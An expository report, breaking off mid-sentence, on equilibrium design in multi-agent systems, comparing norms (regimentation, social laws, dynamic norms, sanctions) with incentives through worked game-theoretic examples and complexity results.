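# Norms and incentives as two ways to design equilibria in multi-agent systems

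## Two ways to change what self-interested agents do

Equilibrium design is the problem of changing an existing game so that some or all of the outcomes its self-interested players settle on have a property that an outside designer wants. Researchers in game theory and computer science study it mostly for multi-agent systems, in which robots, programs or people act in a shared environment, each for its own ends. The designer, called the principal, might be a city that wants less smoke in its streets or an engineer who wants delivery robots to stay out of each other's way.

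The principal can use norms or incentives. A norm is a rule about which actions are permitted, required or forbidden in which situations. An incentive is a reward or tax on states or actions, and it leaves all of them possible and permitted. Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, hold that the two approaches are complementary because incentives work in some places where norms do not. Whether they are right depends on how each tool works, and a very small game can show the basics.

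### The courier game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Here the players are two couriers, A and B, who serve the same town. Each chooses a Clean van or a Dirty one without knowing the other's choice. The Dirty van is cheaper to run, so a courier who drives one can undercut a rival with a Clean one. The table lists courier A's payoff first and courier B's second.

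| | B drives Clean | B drives Dirty |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives Clean** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drives Dirty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B drives Clean, A earns 4 with the Dirty van and 3 with the Clean one. If B drives Dirty, A earns 1 with the Dirty van and 0 with the Clean one. A earns 1 more with the Dirty van in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do, and B can reason the same way. Both drive Dirty and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both drove Clean.

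A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative whatever the others do, and sometimes better. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, regard the avoidance of dominated strategies as rational under any reasonable definition of the word. Most games have no dominant strategies, however, and most of the literature relies on a less demanding idea, the Nash equilibrium: a choice of strategies from which no single agent gains by switching alone. If $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, $s_i$ its strategy and $s_{-i}$ the strategies of everyone else, the condition is

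$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s'_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } s'_i.$$

The only combination that meets this condition is both couriers driving Dirty. Both driving Clean fails because either courier could gain 1 by switching. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and their standard names, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, are temptation (4), reward (3), punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0).

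### Removing Dirty, or repricing it

The principal could take the Dirty van away. Each courier then has one action left, and both earn 3. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) models a law this way, as a set of banned actions that the designer removes from each agent's options. The same bans apply to every agent. Making a forbidden action impossible is called regimentation.

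The principal could instead allow both vans and tax the Dirty one. With a tax of 2, a lone Dirty driver keeps 2 and two Dirty drivers end up with −1 each, while the payoffs for driving Clean stay the same. Clean is now better by 1 whatever the rival does, so both couriers drive Clean and nobody pays the tax. A reward of 2 for driving Clean has the same effect on their choice, but the principal must pay 4 in total for as long as the scheme works. A third design makes a lone Dirty driver pay 2 to the Clean one, which also makes Clean dominant and costs the principal nothing. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines when incentives under constraints of this kind, namely budget balance (the payments cancel out) and individual rationality (no agent loses by taking part), can steer agents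 to an equilibrium with the highest attainable total welfare.

Norms with penalties fall between removal and taxation. The principal forbids the Dirty van but leaves it physically available, and fines anyone who drives it. *Ruling the Blocks World* (Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, 2009) treats regimentation and enforcement by penalties as two edits to the same game tree. Regimentation cuts off the branch that leads to a violation, while enforcement keeps every branch and changes the final payoffs so that a violation is still possible but irrational.

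With certain detection, a fine of 2 and a tax of 2 produce identical payoff tables for the couriers. The fine differs in that the principal classes a Dirty trip as a violation, and the penalty follows from that classification. In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues use a train station as a practical example. The station can install gates that keep anyone without a ticket off the platform, or it can let everyone through, which avoids queues, and fine the people it finds there without one. Gates sharply reduce the agents' autonomy, whereas fines preserve it but require the station to observe who has no ticket.

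A norm is enforceable, then, if the principal can regiment it or can back it with sanctions that make compliance an equilibrium.

### The principal inherits the game

Equilibrium design is related to mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies which rules would lead self-interested people to a good result. A mechanism designer writes the rules, and so could abolish the couriers' competition and auction a single delivery licence. In equilibrium design, the two couriers, the two vans and the original payoffs are already in place, and the principal can only modify them.

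Monderer and Tennenholtz give reasons why this is the common situation. A network manager cannot simply replace the communication protocols of a running system, and a broker cannot rewrite the rules under which an auction house sells. The interested party in their model also cannot prohibit strategies or make anyone pay. It can only promise payments for particular outcomes, and the promises work because the agents trust it to pay.

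*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib, Perelli and Wooldridge, 2021), first presented in 2019, introduced the term "equilibrium design". A longer paper by the same four researchers, *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2024), returns to the contrast with mechanism design and adds a difference of purpose. A mechanism designer cares about the payoffs the players end up with, whereas the principal in equilibrium design cares first about how the system behaves. Because the principal may reward some agents and neglect others to secure that behaviour, the paper introduces welfare constraints separately.

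Usage varies. Bulling and Dastani's *Norm-based mechanism design* uses the older term, "mechanism design", for work with norms and sanctions. This report uses "equilibrium design" for both norms and incentives, provided the principal starts from a game somebody else has made.

### Play that goes on

Couriers choose a van every morning, and robots move thousands of times a day. The usual model for such repeated choices is the concurrent game, which Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023) set out in a standard form in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*. The game has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state. In every round, all agents choose actions at the same time, and their actions and the current state determine the next state. Play continues for ever, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is called a run. A strategy is a machine with finite memory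 that takes in what has happened and outputs the next action. For example, "Drive Clean until the other courier drives Dirty, then drive Dirty for ever" needs a memory with only two settings.

Adding up payoffs over an endless run is useless, since the sum usually has no limit. Much of the literature uses the mean payoff, the long-run average reward per round:

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} r_k,$$

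where $r_k$ is the reward in round $k$. The lower limit (lim inf) gives an answer even when the averages never settle down. A courier who earns 1 a day for the first year and 3 a day from then on has a mean payoff of 3, because any finite opening washes out.

The principal also needs a way to describe good behaviour over a whole run. Researchers use temporal logic for this, borrowing it from software verification. Linear Temporal Logic adds the operators "next" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". These can be used to define "eventually" and "always", which can be nested as "always eventually" to mean "again and again". A temporal logic specification is a formula in such a language, for example "the two robots never occupy the same square" or "each courier delivers again and again".

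When the courier game is repeated, both couriers can use the two-setting strategy just described. A courier who deviates gains 1 on the first day, but its rival plays Dirty from then on, so it can earn at most 1 a day and its mean payoff drops from 3 to at most 1. Clean for ever is therefore an equilibrium even without a principal, and so is Dirty for ever. Gutierrez and colleagues prove the general rule for mean-payoff games: a run can result from an equilibrium when each agent's payoff is at least the level to which the others could hold that agent after a deviation. For the couriers that level is 1, and many runs give both of them at least that much.

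The threats that sustain good outcomes in repeated play can also undo the effect of a tax. With the tax of 2 on Dirty, the couriers can take turns, one driving Dirty and the other Clean, and swap each day. Each then averages 1 a day. If either departs from this pattern, the other drives Dirty forever, and the deviator can then earn at most 0 a day. Alternating is therefore an equilibrium, although in a single round the same tax would make both drive Clean. From here on, the couriers choose once unless the text mentions repetition.

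### Some equilibria or all of them

Because the changed game can have several equilibria, the principal can succeed in two senses. Weak implementation requires that at least one equilibrium of the changed game has the wanted property. Strong implementation requires that the changed game has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium has the property. Najib and Perelli associate weak implementation with an optimistic principal, which expects the agents to reach the equilibrium that suits it best, and strong implementation with a pessimistic one, which prepares for the worst. Perelli (2019), in *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, uses the labels E-Nash and A-Nash, though his A-Nash condition also holds for a game with no equilibria.

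In the one-round courier game, the size of the tax determines whether the implementation is weak or strong. At a tax of exactly 1, a courier earns the same from Dirty and Clean whatever the rival does. All four combinations are then equilibria, including both driving Clean, so the principal has only a weak implementation. At any tax above 1, both driving Clean is the only equilibrium, so the implementation is strong.

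Perelli gives an example of a bad equilibrium that benefits nobody. Two agents on a file-sharing network each want to download the other's data again and again. If both keep uploading, both are satisfied. If neither ever uploads, neither is satisfied, but this is also an equilibrium because an agent's uploads don't affect its own downloads.

Gutierrez and colleagues show how a principal can remove bad equilibria with money. Two robots shuttle between opposite corners of a grid of three squares by two. Every move costs a robot 1 and every arrival at a target corner pays 3, so a two-move trip nets 1, or ½ per move. The shortest trips pass through one of two middle squares. The robots never meet if they use different middle squares, but if they use the same one, they land on it together repeatedly, and neither gains by switching because the other route is no shorter. The principal then pays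 one robot an extra 1 whenever it reaches a corner from one middle square, and pays the other robot the same bonus for using the other middle square. Each robot can average 1 per move on its subsidised route and less on any alternative. In every equilibrium of the new game, the robots end up on separate routes for good.

The principal in that model has a fixed budget for rewards. Without a limit, the question would often be trivial, because the principal could offer rewards large enough to induce any behaviour the system can produce.

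### The claim that the two tools are complementary

Najib and Perelli design incentives with reward machines, which are finite-state devices that reward agents according to the history of play. At the end of their review of earlier work, they argue that incentive-based design complements norm-based design, because a principal sometimes cannot enforce a norm and can only offer incentives. They support this with one example, London's emission charge, but no theorem. They leave combining norms with reward machines to future work.

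The claim is easy to accept if a norm is something that disables actions, as it is in their paper. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, mention the rule that readers must return library books within two weeks, which no library can make impossible to break. A city may also be unable to keep Dirty vans off its streets but still able to charge for them.

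The claim that incentives reach further than norms is harder to defend if norms can include penalties. A principal who can identify a Dirty van well enough to tax it can usually identify it well enough to fine it, and the couriers face the same payoffs either way. Incentives reach further only when the principal lacks something that a fine requires and a payment to the couriers does not, most obviously legal authority. Monderer and Tennenholtz's interested party has no power to collect fines, but it could pay both couriers to drive Clean. This example supports the claim better than the London charge, which is itself a compulsory payment.

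Cost may matter as much as authority. Alechina, Logan and Perelli point out in *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* that a norm can be too expensive for a system's operator to enforce, and that a norm which costs users too much may keep them from joining.

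## Norms that make actions impossible

Regimentation begins with a complete model of a game: its states, the actions open to each agent in each state, and what each agent wants. The principal deletes some actions in some states, for all agents or only some, and then has to work out the equilibria of the smaller game again.

Deleting an action changes the equilibria in two ways. Any combination of strategies that relied on the action disappears. A combination that was not an equilibrium because someone could gain by switching to the deleted action may become one. When the principal takes the Dirty van from both couriers, the equilibrium in which both drive Dirty disappears, and both driving Clean becomes an equilibrium.

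Removing an action from only some agents can make the outcome worse. If the principal takes the Dirty van from A only, B still prefers to drive Dirty, so A earns 0 and B earns 4. In repeated play without the ban, both couriers driving Clean every day is an equilibrium because each can retaliate by driving Dirty. The ban destroys this good equilibrium because A can no longer retaliate, so B drives Dirty every day.

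### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) gave the first formal treatment of how to find suitable prohibitions. One of its examples was a planned building at Stanford where about a hundred mobile robots would move around, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated each one might have to do so at every step. A rule such as "keep to the right of the path" prevents head-on collisions without a central planner or negotiation. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a rule a social law.

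The case study is an $n$ by $n$ grid where robots receive target squares at random times and collide if two occupy the same square. If the robots cannot sense one another, a law can require them all to keep moving along a single circuit that snakes through the whole grid. This prevents collisions, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach a neighboring square.

Robots that can sense their immediate neighbours can do better. Under their law, a coarse network of one-way streets covers the grid, the first robot to reach a junction has priority, and robots follow a fixed pattern of movement inside each block. A trip that would take a lone robot $t$ steps takes about $t + 2n$ on a large grid, as long as the number of robots grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$. A trip of $n$ squares therefore takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. The robots still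 plan their own routes and choose the order of their errands.

In the general model, a social law is a list of pairs $(a, \varphi)$, each of which prohibits action $a$ in every state where the condition $\varphi$ is true. The designer also marks certain states as focal, meaning that agents may need to travel between them. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that is guaranteed to take it from one to the other, whatever legal actions the other agents take. A useful law therefore has to stop agents from blocking each other without prohibiting the moves they need, as a ban on all motion would.

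Several useful laws may exist for the same system. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) proposed choosing one that constrains agents as little as possible, so that they can adapt when their abilities or objectives change.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove this by turning a standard logic puzzle into a law-design problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not-z", and the solver must make every clause true. Each clause becomes a step the agent must take, in this example with an action that stands for x, y or not-z. The action for x works only if the law bans the action for not-x. The designer must choose which action in each opposed pair to ban while leaving a working action for every step, which is equivalent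 to solving the puzzle. This is difficult because a ban that makes one step possible may remove an action that another step needs.

The problem becomes easy under some restrictions. One set of restrictions is that each state has few possible moves, the number of focal states is fixed, and plans are short and predictable. Another is that an agent's state divides into a few components, such as location and arm position, each of which depends on only a few laws.

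Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys, and they don't say what happens if some disobey. Tennenholtz (1998) later observed that if each agent has its own designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. Regimentation avoids that problem, but the agents still pursue their own interests with their remaining actions, so the principal needs to know what they will choose.

### Normative synthesis

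Perelli's model includes that choice. Each agent controls some on-off variables and picks a command in every round to set them. Each agent also has a goal written in Linear Temporal Logic and prefers any run that meets it to any run that does not.

Some of these games have no equilibrium. Suppose each of two agents controls a lamp. One wants the lamps to match in the first round, and the other wants them to differ. Whichever agent is disappointed could have done better by switching its lamp, so no combination of strategies is an equilibrium. Perelli developed normative synthesis partly for such cases, since methods that check a system's equilibria are of little help when it has none.

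A norm in his model is a finite-state machine that reads the variables and disables a set of commands in each round. The agents choose from the commands that remain. In the lamp game, a norm could disable the first agent's "on" command in the first round. The second agent then turns its own lamp on and gets what it wants, and the first agent has no alternative, so the game has an equilibrium.

Perelli's file-sharing network, in which two agents each want the other's data, needs a norm for a different reason. An upload by one agent reaches the other a round later. Suppose the operator requires that the two agents never download at the same time, because that would overload the system. This already holds in one equilibrium, where the first agent uploads every second round and the second agent copies what the first did a round earlier. Weak implementation therefore needs no norm.

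Strong implementation needs a norm because uploading in every round is also an equilibrium for the two agents, and it violates the requirement. Perelli's norm disables the first agent's upload command in odd rounds and the second agent's in even rounds. The agents can no longer upload simultaneously, so every equilibrium meets the requirement.

The equilibrium in which nobody ever uploads survives, since two agents that download nothing cannot overload anything. To remove it, the operator would also have to require that both agents receive data again and again. Switching off uploads cannot achieve this, so the norm would also have to switch off the command for *not* uploading, for the second agent in odd rounds and for the first in even rounds. This would leave each agent exactly one command in every round.

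Perelli's main theorem rests on the same construction. He shows that norms can solve every admissible instance of the problem, and an instance is admissible under two conditions:

- The principal can switch off every command of every agent.
- At least one run of the original game has the wanted property.

The proof starts from a run with the property and constructs a norm that allows each agent, in each round, only the command needed for the next step of that run. A finite machine is enough because the run can be chosen so that it eventually repeats. Only one combination of strategies remains, and no agent can deviate from it, so it is an equilibrium. Since there is no other equilibrium, the norm achieves both weak and strong implementation. By the same argument, a principal with this much control can give any game an equilibrium.

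The construction does not depend on the agents' goals. The norm specifies what every agent does, and the result is an equilibrium only because no agent has an alternative. The theorem therefore establishes the limit of regimentation. A principal with complete control over actions can obtain any behaviour the system can already produce, but cannot create new behaviour by removing actions.

The agents' goals start to matter when the principal can switch off only some commands. An operator who controls only the upload commands can prevent overload but cannot guarantee that anyone receives data, because no norm restricting uploads removes the equilibrium in which nobody uploads. For these cases, Perelli turns the search for a norm into a search for a strategy. He adds a player who can only switch commands off, and he splits each round in two. The new player moves first, and the ordinary agents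 then choose from the remaining commands. Each strategy of the new player corresponds to a norm, so existing methods for finding strategies either find a suitable norm or prove that none exists.

### Norms with a memory

A social law restricts actions based only on the current state. Perelli's dynamic norms can also depend on what has happened so far, as many everyday rules do. For example, a rule may limit how many support requests a user can make in a week.

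Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate the idea with two agents. The first can only wait. The second can wait or ask the first for something. If the second asks, the first must work in the next round, and if both wait, the first rests. The designer wants the first agent to get two consecutive rounds of rest after each round of work. After each request, a dynamic norm can ban the second agent from asking again for two rounds.

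A static norm applies the same rule in both rounds of rest. If it permits asking during rest, the second agent can interrupt after one round. If it bans asking during rest, the first agent gets its two rounds, but the second can never ask again. The ban meets the designer's requirement, but it takes away far more freedom than a dynamic norm that also meets it.

Alechina and colleagues write the designer's requirements in Alternating-time Temporal Logic, which describes what groups of agents are able to bring about. The formula $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle \varphi$ means that the agents in group $A$ have strategies that ensure $\varphi$ whatever everyone else does. A designer can use the formula to require that a group has an ability, or negate it to require that the group lacks one. For example, a norm can guarantee that each ambulance is able to park in its own bay at a hospital by making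 it illegal for anyone else to park there. A norm that bans fast driving only for a group of delinquents makes them unable to hold a road race and still lets ambulances drive fast. Banning fast driving for everybody would also prevent the race, but ambulances would lose an ability they need.

With this approach, the designer does not need to know what the agents want. Perelli's method requires each agent's goal as an input, and a designer rarely has that information in an open system, where different organisations build the agents. However, a designer who does not use the agents' goals has to plan for everything the agents are able to do, including things they would never want to do, and this can require more prohibitions than designing an equilibrium would.

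New norms can also undo what old ones achieved. A general limit of 20 miles per hour stops the racers but also slows the ambulances. Alechina and colleagues recommend that whenever designers synthesise another norm, they require it to meet the old requirements as well as the new one. They also study how to meet a new requirement by repealing existing norms. Their method tests all $2^k$ sets of norms that could be repealed when $k$ norms are in force.

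### What prohibitions cost

Perelli considers two kinds of cost. The first is a one-off charge for making a command switchable. The principal looks for the cheapest set of switchable commands that allows some suitable norm. Perelli's procedure checks the sets from cheapest to most expensive and stops at the first that works.

The other cost recurs every time the norm switches a command off. Perelli models it as energy. A generator adds $c$ units per round to a store that holds at most $c_{\max}$, and each prohibition draws on the store. If the store holds $l$ units now and this round's prohibitions use $e$, the next level is

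$$l' = \min\{c_{\max},\; l + c - e\}.$$

The store's level must stay above zero once play is under way. The file-sharing norm keeps one upload command switched off in every round. If this uses 3 units a round and the generator supplies 2, the store eventually runs out, however large it is. The generator could sustain a norm that acted every second round, but both agents could then upload in the other rounds. The store also starts empty, so a norm cannot switch anything off in the first round or achieve a property that depends on a prohibition from the start.

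In their later work on minimum-cost norms, Alechina and colleagues let the cost of a prohibition include what the agents lose by it. In one example, an ambulance travels north and south through a crossing, another vehicle travels east and west, and they crash if both go at once. A traffic light is a dynamic norm with two settings that stops the vehicles alternately. If stopping the ambulance for one step costs 100 and stopping the other vehicle costs 1, the traffic light has a maximum cost of 100 in any step and an average cost of 50.5.

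Maximum cost and average cost suit different purposes. A short lockdown in a pandemic has a high maximum cost, because it restricts people severely while it lasts, but a low average cost over a long period. Alechina and colleagues show that synthesising a norm is equally hard in the worst case with or without a limit on the maximum cost.

Minimising the average cost is sometimes impossible, as the crossing example shows. Suppose the only requirement is that the ambulance can keep crossing without a crash. A norm that stops the other vehicle in every tenth step meets this requirement at an average cost of 0.1. If the norm acts in every hundredth step instead, the average falls to 0.01, and acting less often always lowers it further. To bring the average down to zero while the ambulance keeps crossing, the gaps between its turns would have to grow without limit, and a machine with finite memory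 cannot time them. For a restricted class of requirements, Alechina and colleagues can synthesise a norm whose average cost is within any chosen margin of the best possible value.

The minimum-cost norms make the ambulance wait longer and longer because the requirement doesn't limit its waiting time.

### Adding actions as well as removing them

A norm can only take options away, and sometimes those that remain are not good enough. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) presents a logic in which a designer can both grant and revoke actions. In its main example, two robots carry an oxygen tank to a patient, Bob. They start in the salon, and the tank moves only if both go in the same direction. One robot can go left or right, while the other can only go left. To reach Bob's room, they must go left twice, which takes the tank across a warm balcony where it should not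 be.

A prohibition alone cannot solve this. If the designer stops the first robot from going left, the robots can never move in the same direction and the tank stays in the salon. The designer first has to let the second robot go right, so that both robots can go right and take the tank straight to Bob. Removing the first robot's option to go left everywhere outside Bob's room then prevents the tank from reaching the balcony before it reaches Bob. These changes make delivery possible but don't guarantee it, because the second robot may keep choosing left and the tank would then not move.

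Any such logic has to settle what happens when a prohibition would leave an agent with nothing to do. Galimullin and colleagues require every agent to have at least one action in each state. If an update would remove all of an agent's actions in a state, the agent keeps them all there, so an overly broad prohibition has no effect on that agent in that state. Alechina and colleagues' work on costs instead includes a "do nothing" action that no norm can make illegal. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic in which a designer can redirect transitions, add states and change which facts hold in a state. In that logic, a regimenting norm sends a forbidden move back to the state it came from, so agents can still attempt the move but the state doesn't change.

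A designer can also change a system while it is running. Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann (2026), in *On Angels and Demons*, model a security engineer who removes links between the modules of a computer system as a user moves through it. With a budget of 2 units per move, the engineer can cut the links to the administration module before the user gets there, choosing which to cut first based on where the user is. The engineer can also add links. A user who mistypes a password ends up in an error state with no exit, and for 1 unit the engineer can add a link back to the login page. The user can then leave the error state but doesn't have to, because adding options only makes an outcome available, whereas removing them can force one.

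### How hard it is to find a norm

The table gives the worst-case difficulty of the main problems, in the classes that computer scientists use.

| Problem | Source | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Find a useful social law | Shoham and Tennenholtz | NP-complete |
| Check whether a given change to the agents' actions works | Galimullin and colleagues | P-complete |
| Find a change of limited size that works | Galimullin and colleagues | NP-complete |
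| Find a norm when every command can be switched off | Perelli | PSPACE-complete |
| Weak implementation when only some commands can be switched off | Perelli | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strong implementation when only some commands can be switched off | Perelli | in 3EXPTIME |
| Find a dynamic norm that guarantees a group an ability | Alechina and colleagues | in 2EXPTIME |
| Find a dynamic norm that denies a group an ability | Alechina and colleagues | in 3EXPTIME |

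A computer can solve a problem in P in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input. A problem in PSPACE needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. Problems in 2EXPTIME may take time on the order of $2^{2^{p(n)}}$, where $n$ is the size of the input and $p$ is a polynomial, and for 3EXPTIME this rises to $2^{2^{2^{p(n)}}}$. Even $2^{2^n}$ exceeds four billion at $n = 5$.

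The rows do not all measure the input in the same way. Shoham and Tennenholtz count the system's states. Perelli describes a system by its variables, and 30 on-off variables give about a billion states, so a short description can define a very large game. Much of the difficulty also comes from the temporal logic goals. Perelli points out that finding a norm is no harder than the corresponding problems in equilibrium analysis, and his two kinds of cost do not change the difficulty classes.

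*Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) studies laws that can permit an action only where some group of agents is able to secure a given result. Finding a law with these richer conditions is still NP-complete, as it is for laws with simple true-or-false conditions.

### What the guarantee assumes

Perelli's theorem requires that the principal control which actions are available to the agents. In his model, an agent cannot choose a command that the norm has disabled, however much it would gain. An engineer who runs a platform for software agents may have this control, because the platform can reject commands. A city has it only where it can install something like a gate or a lock. Elsewhere, the city must leave the action possible and penalize it, or do without the norm.

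The principal must also be able to observe whatever the norm depends on. The file-sharing norm depends only on the number of rounds, so a clock is enough. To enforce the norm that protects the first agent's rest, the principal must register every request. In Perelli's general model, a norm can depend on every variable in the system.

The model must also list every action that matters. Shoham and Tennenholtz start from a fixed set of actions. In the logic of Galimullin and colleagues, a designer can grant new actions, but only from a list drawn up in advance. Suppose each courier can also remove the filter from its Clean van, which makes the van as cheap to run, and as dirty, as the one the city has banned. The city's model omits this action, so it shows both couriers earning 3 after the ban, when in fact both remove their filters and earn 1 each, as they did before the ban.

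## Norms backed by penalties

A principal who could make an action impossible may instead leave it possible and punish it. Grossi and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between regimentation, which prevents the action, and enforcement, which punishes it. Regimentation is conceptually simpler and makes a system more predictable, which helps when agents are prone to mistakes, but it makes the system less flexible and less efficient. Policy makers make mistakes too, because they write norms under uncertainty. Grossi and colleagues think most people prefer enforcement for this reason, at least where the legal system is reliable.

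Suppose courier A's Clean van breaks down on a morning when A has medicine to deliver. If the city has locked the Dirty van away, the patient has to wait, but if the city only fines Dirty trips, A can deliver the medicine and pay the fine. If a Dirty trip is normally worth 1 to A but worth 10 that morning, a fine of 2 deters the ordinary trips but not the urgent one. It also doesn't deter any other trip worth more than 2 to A, even if no one else would call it urgent.

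Alternatively, the principal can write the exception into the sanction. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) favour sanctions because they promote compliance but still leave the decision to the agent. They extend a programming language for norms so that sanctions have their own rules, separate from the norms they back. In their example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline, a sanction rule creates a fine unless she is in an emergency. Her obligation still applies in an emergency, but missing it has no consequence. If a fine is created, another norm gives an agent called Bob two seconds to apply it, and a sanction removes him from the system if he fails to.

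An agent can exploit exceptions to a norm by claiming an emergency that never happened, which may be one reason to avoid exceptions. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* that categorical rules help societies manage ambiguity about who is failing to cooperate, even where case-by-case reasoning could give better results.

A principal may also be able to undo a violation. Under what Grossi and colleagues call a retarded precondition, the system checks a condition only after the action and reverses the action if the condition fails. Their example is a norm against throwing a six with a die. Ordinary regimentation would have to ban throwing altogether, whereas a late check lets agents throw and cancels the sixes. This works only for actions that can be reversed, such as a database update, and not for releasing soot into a city's air.

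### Bulling and Dastani's model

A principal who relies on penalties has to work out whether they will change what the agents choose. Bulling and Dastani's *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (2011) sets out a formal way to do this. It starts from a concurrent game in which each state is a list of the facts that are true there, such as "the car is parked". Every combination of actions has a precondition, which determines in which states the agents can use it, and an effect, which makes facts true or false. Strategies are memoryless, so an agent chooses its action from the current state alone and can retaliate for a rival's earlier action only if the state records that action.

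The principal adds a norm set, which has two parts. Counts-as rules define violations, and sanction rules attach consequences to them. For a parking norm, the rules are

$$\{\text{carParked}, \neg\text{Pay}\} \Rightarrow \{\text{violPark}\}, \qquad \{\text{violPark}\} \Rightarrow \{\text{fine50}\}.$$

A car parked without payment counts as a parking violation, and a parking violation leads to a fine of 50 euros. To apply a norm set, the principal marks every violation in each state, including any that follow from other violations. The sanctions then change the facts in the marked states. The result is a new game, whose equilibria the principal can examine.

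Each agent's preferences take the form of a ranked list of temporal logic formulas, each with a value. The first formula on the list that is true of a run determines the agent's payoff. A driver might have this list:

- "I park, and I never pay or receive a fine" is worth 3.
- "I park and never receive a fine" is worth 2.
- Anything else is worth 0.

Without the norm, the driver parks for free and gets a payoff of 3. If free parking leads to a fine, its payoff is 0, so the driver does better to pay for parking and get 2. The fine affects this choice only because the driver's list of preferences mentions it. Bulling and Dastani suggest modelling agents who are insensitive to sanctions by giving them preferences about facts that no sanction can change.

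The principal specifies what it wants with a function that assigns a temporal logic formula to each combination of preferences the agents might have. A norm set implements this function if, for every such combination, every Nash equilibrium of the new game produces a run that satisfies the corresponding formula. This is strong implementation, except that Bulling and Dastani's condition also holds when the new game has no equilibrium. The principal needs a list of the agents' possible preferences but, unlike in Perelli's method, does not need to know which ones they actually have.

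### An example with two coins

In Bulling and Dastani's worked example, two agents each show heads or tails. In the next round they do nothing and the game returns to its start. Two markers, $m_1$ and $m_2$, record the result. Agent 1 wants both markers to be on together at some point, and agent 2 wants $m_2$ to be on at some point. An agent gets 1 if it achieves its goal and 0 otherwise. The principal wants the markers never to be on together.

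| Coins shown | Markers on, before the norm | Payoffs before the norm | Payoffs after the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | none | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both tails | $m_1$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One of each | $m_1$ and $m_2$ | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Before the norm is added, the only equilibria are the two in which the agents show different sides, and the principal wants neither. The norm set has one counts-as rule, which makes it a violation to have both markers on, and one sanction rule, which switches $m_1$ off after a violation.

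The state with both markers on therefore becomes a state with only $m_2$ on. Showing different sides used to lead to the old state, which no longer exists. Under Bulling and Dastani's definitions, agents can use a combination of actions only if it leads to a state of the game, so they can no longer show different sides. Strategies that would require them to do so get a payoff of −1. It is now an equilibrium for both agents to show heads or for both to show tails, because an agent who switched alone would drop from 0 to −1. The markers are never on together in either equilibrium, so the norm set implements what the principal wants. The agents now get 0 each instead of 1.

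The same norm set also works for a second pair of preferences, in which agent 1 wants $m_1$ to stay off forever and agent 2 wants a marker to come on, but never both markers at once.

The norm set contains a sanction, but it works as regimentation here because it makes the forbidden combination impossible. Taken literally, the 2011 definitions would also turn the parking norm into regimentation. Parking without paying leads to a state without a fine, and the norm set replaces that state with one that includes the fine. To model a fine that a driver can choose to risk, the designer has to make parking without paying lead to the state with the fine.

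Bulling and Dastani point out that the model also gives the principal too much power by letting a norm set change any fact, including those the agents care about most. The principal can therefore steer the agents almost arbitrarily. Bulling and Dastani suggest allowing norms to change only a fixed set of facts. For example, a city can add a fine to a driver's record, but it cannot move a parked car just by passing a rule.

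### Checking a norm set and finding one

A norm set fails if some combination of strategies produces an unwanted run and no agent could gain by switching strategies. This condition has the form "there is a combination such that, for every switch, ...". Checking that a norm set works is the complementary problem, and it is $\Pi_2^P$-complete.

Deciding whether any suitable norm set exists adds another layer, because there must be a norm set such that, for every combination of strategies, either the run is acceptable or some agent has a profitable switch. This problem is complete for $\Sigma_3^P$. Both classes are in the polynomial hierarchy, where each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" adds a level. NP is on the first level, and these problems are on the second and third. In their longer 2016 paper, Bulling and Dastani place the problems on the same two levels and add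 a language for writing environments with norms as executable programs.

The whole hierarchy lies within PSPACE, so these problems look much easier than Perelli's, which can take doubly exponential time when the principal controls only some commands. Part of the gap arises because Bulling and Dastani count every state as part of the input, whereas Perelli uses the much shorter description by variables. Bulling and Dastani's agents also have no memory, which leaves far fewer strategies to consider.

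### How large a fine has to be

In Bulling and Dastani's model, every violation brings its sanction. A real monitor misses some. Let $g$ be what an agent gains by breaking a norm, $p$ the probability that the monitor detects the violation, and $f$ the fine. An agent who breaks the norm keeps $g$ if the monitor misses it and ends up with $g - f$ otherwise, so its expected gain is

$$(1-p)\,g + p\,(g-f) = g - pf.$$

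An agent who complies gains 0. Compliance is therefore at least as good as violation when

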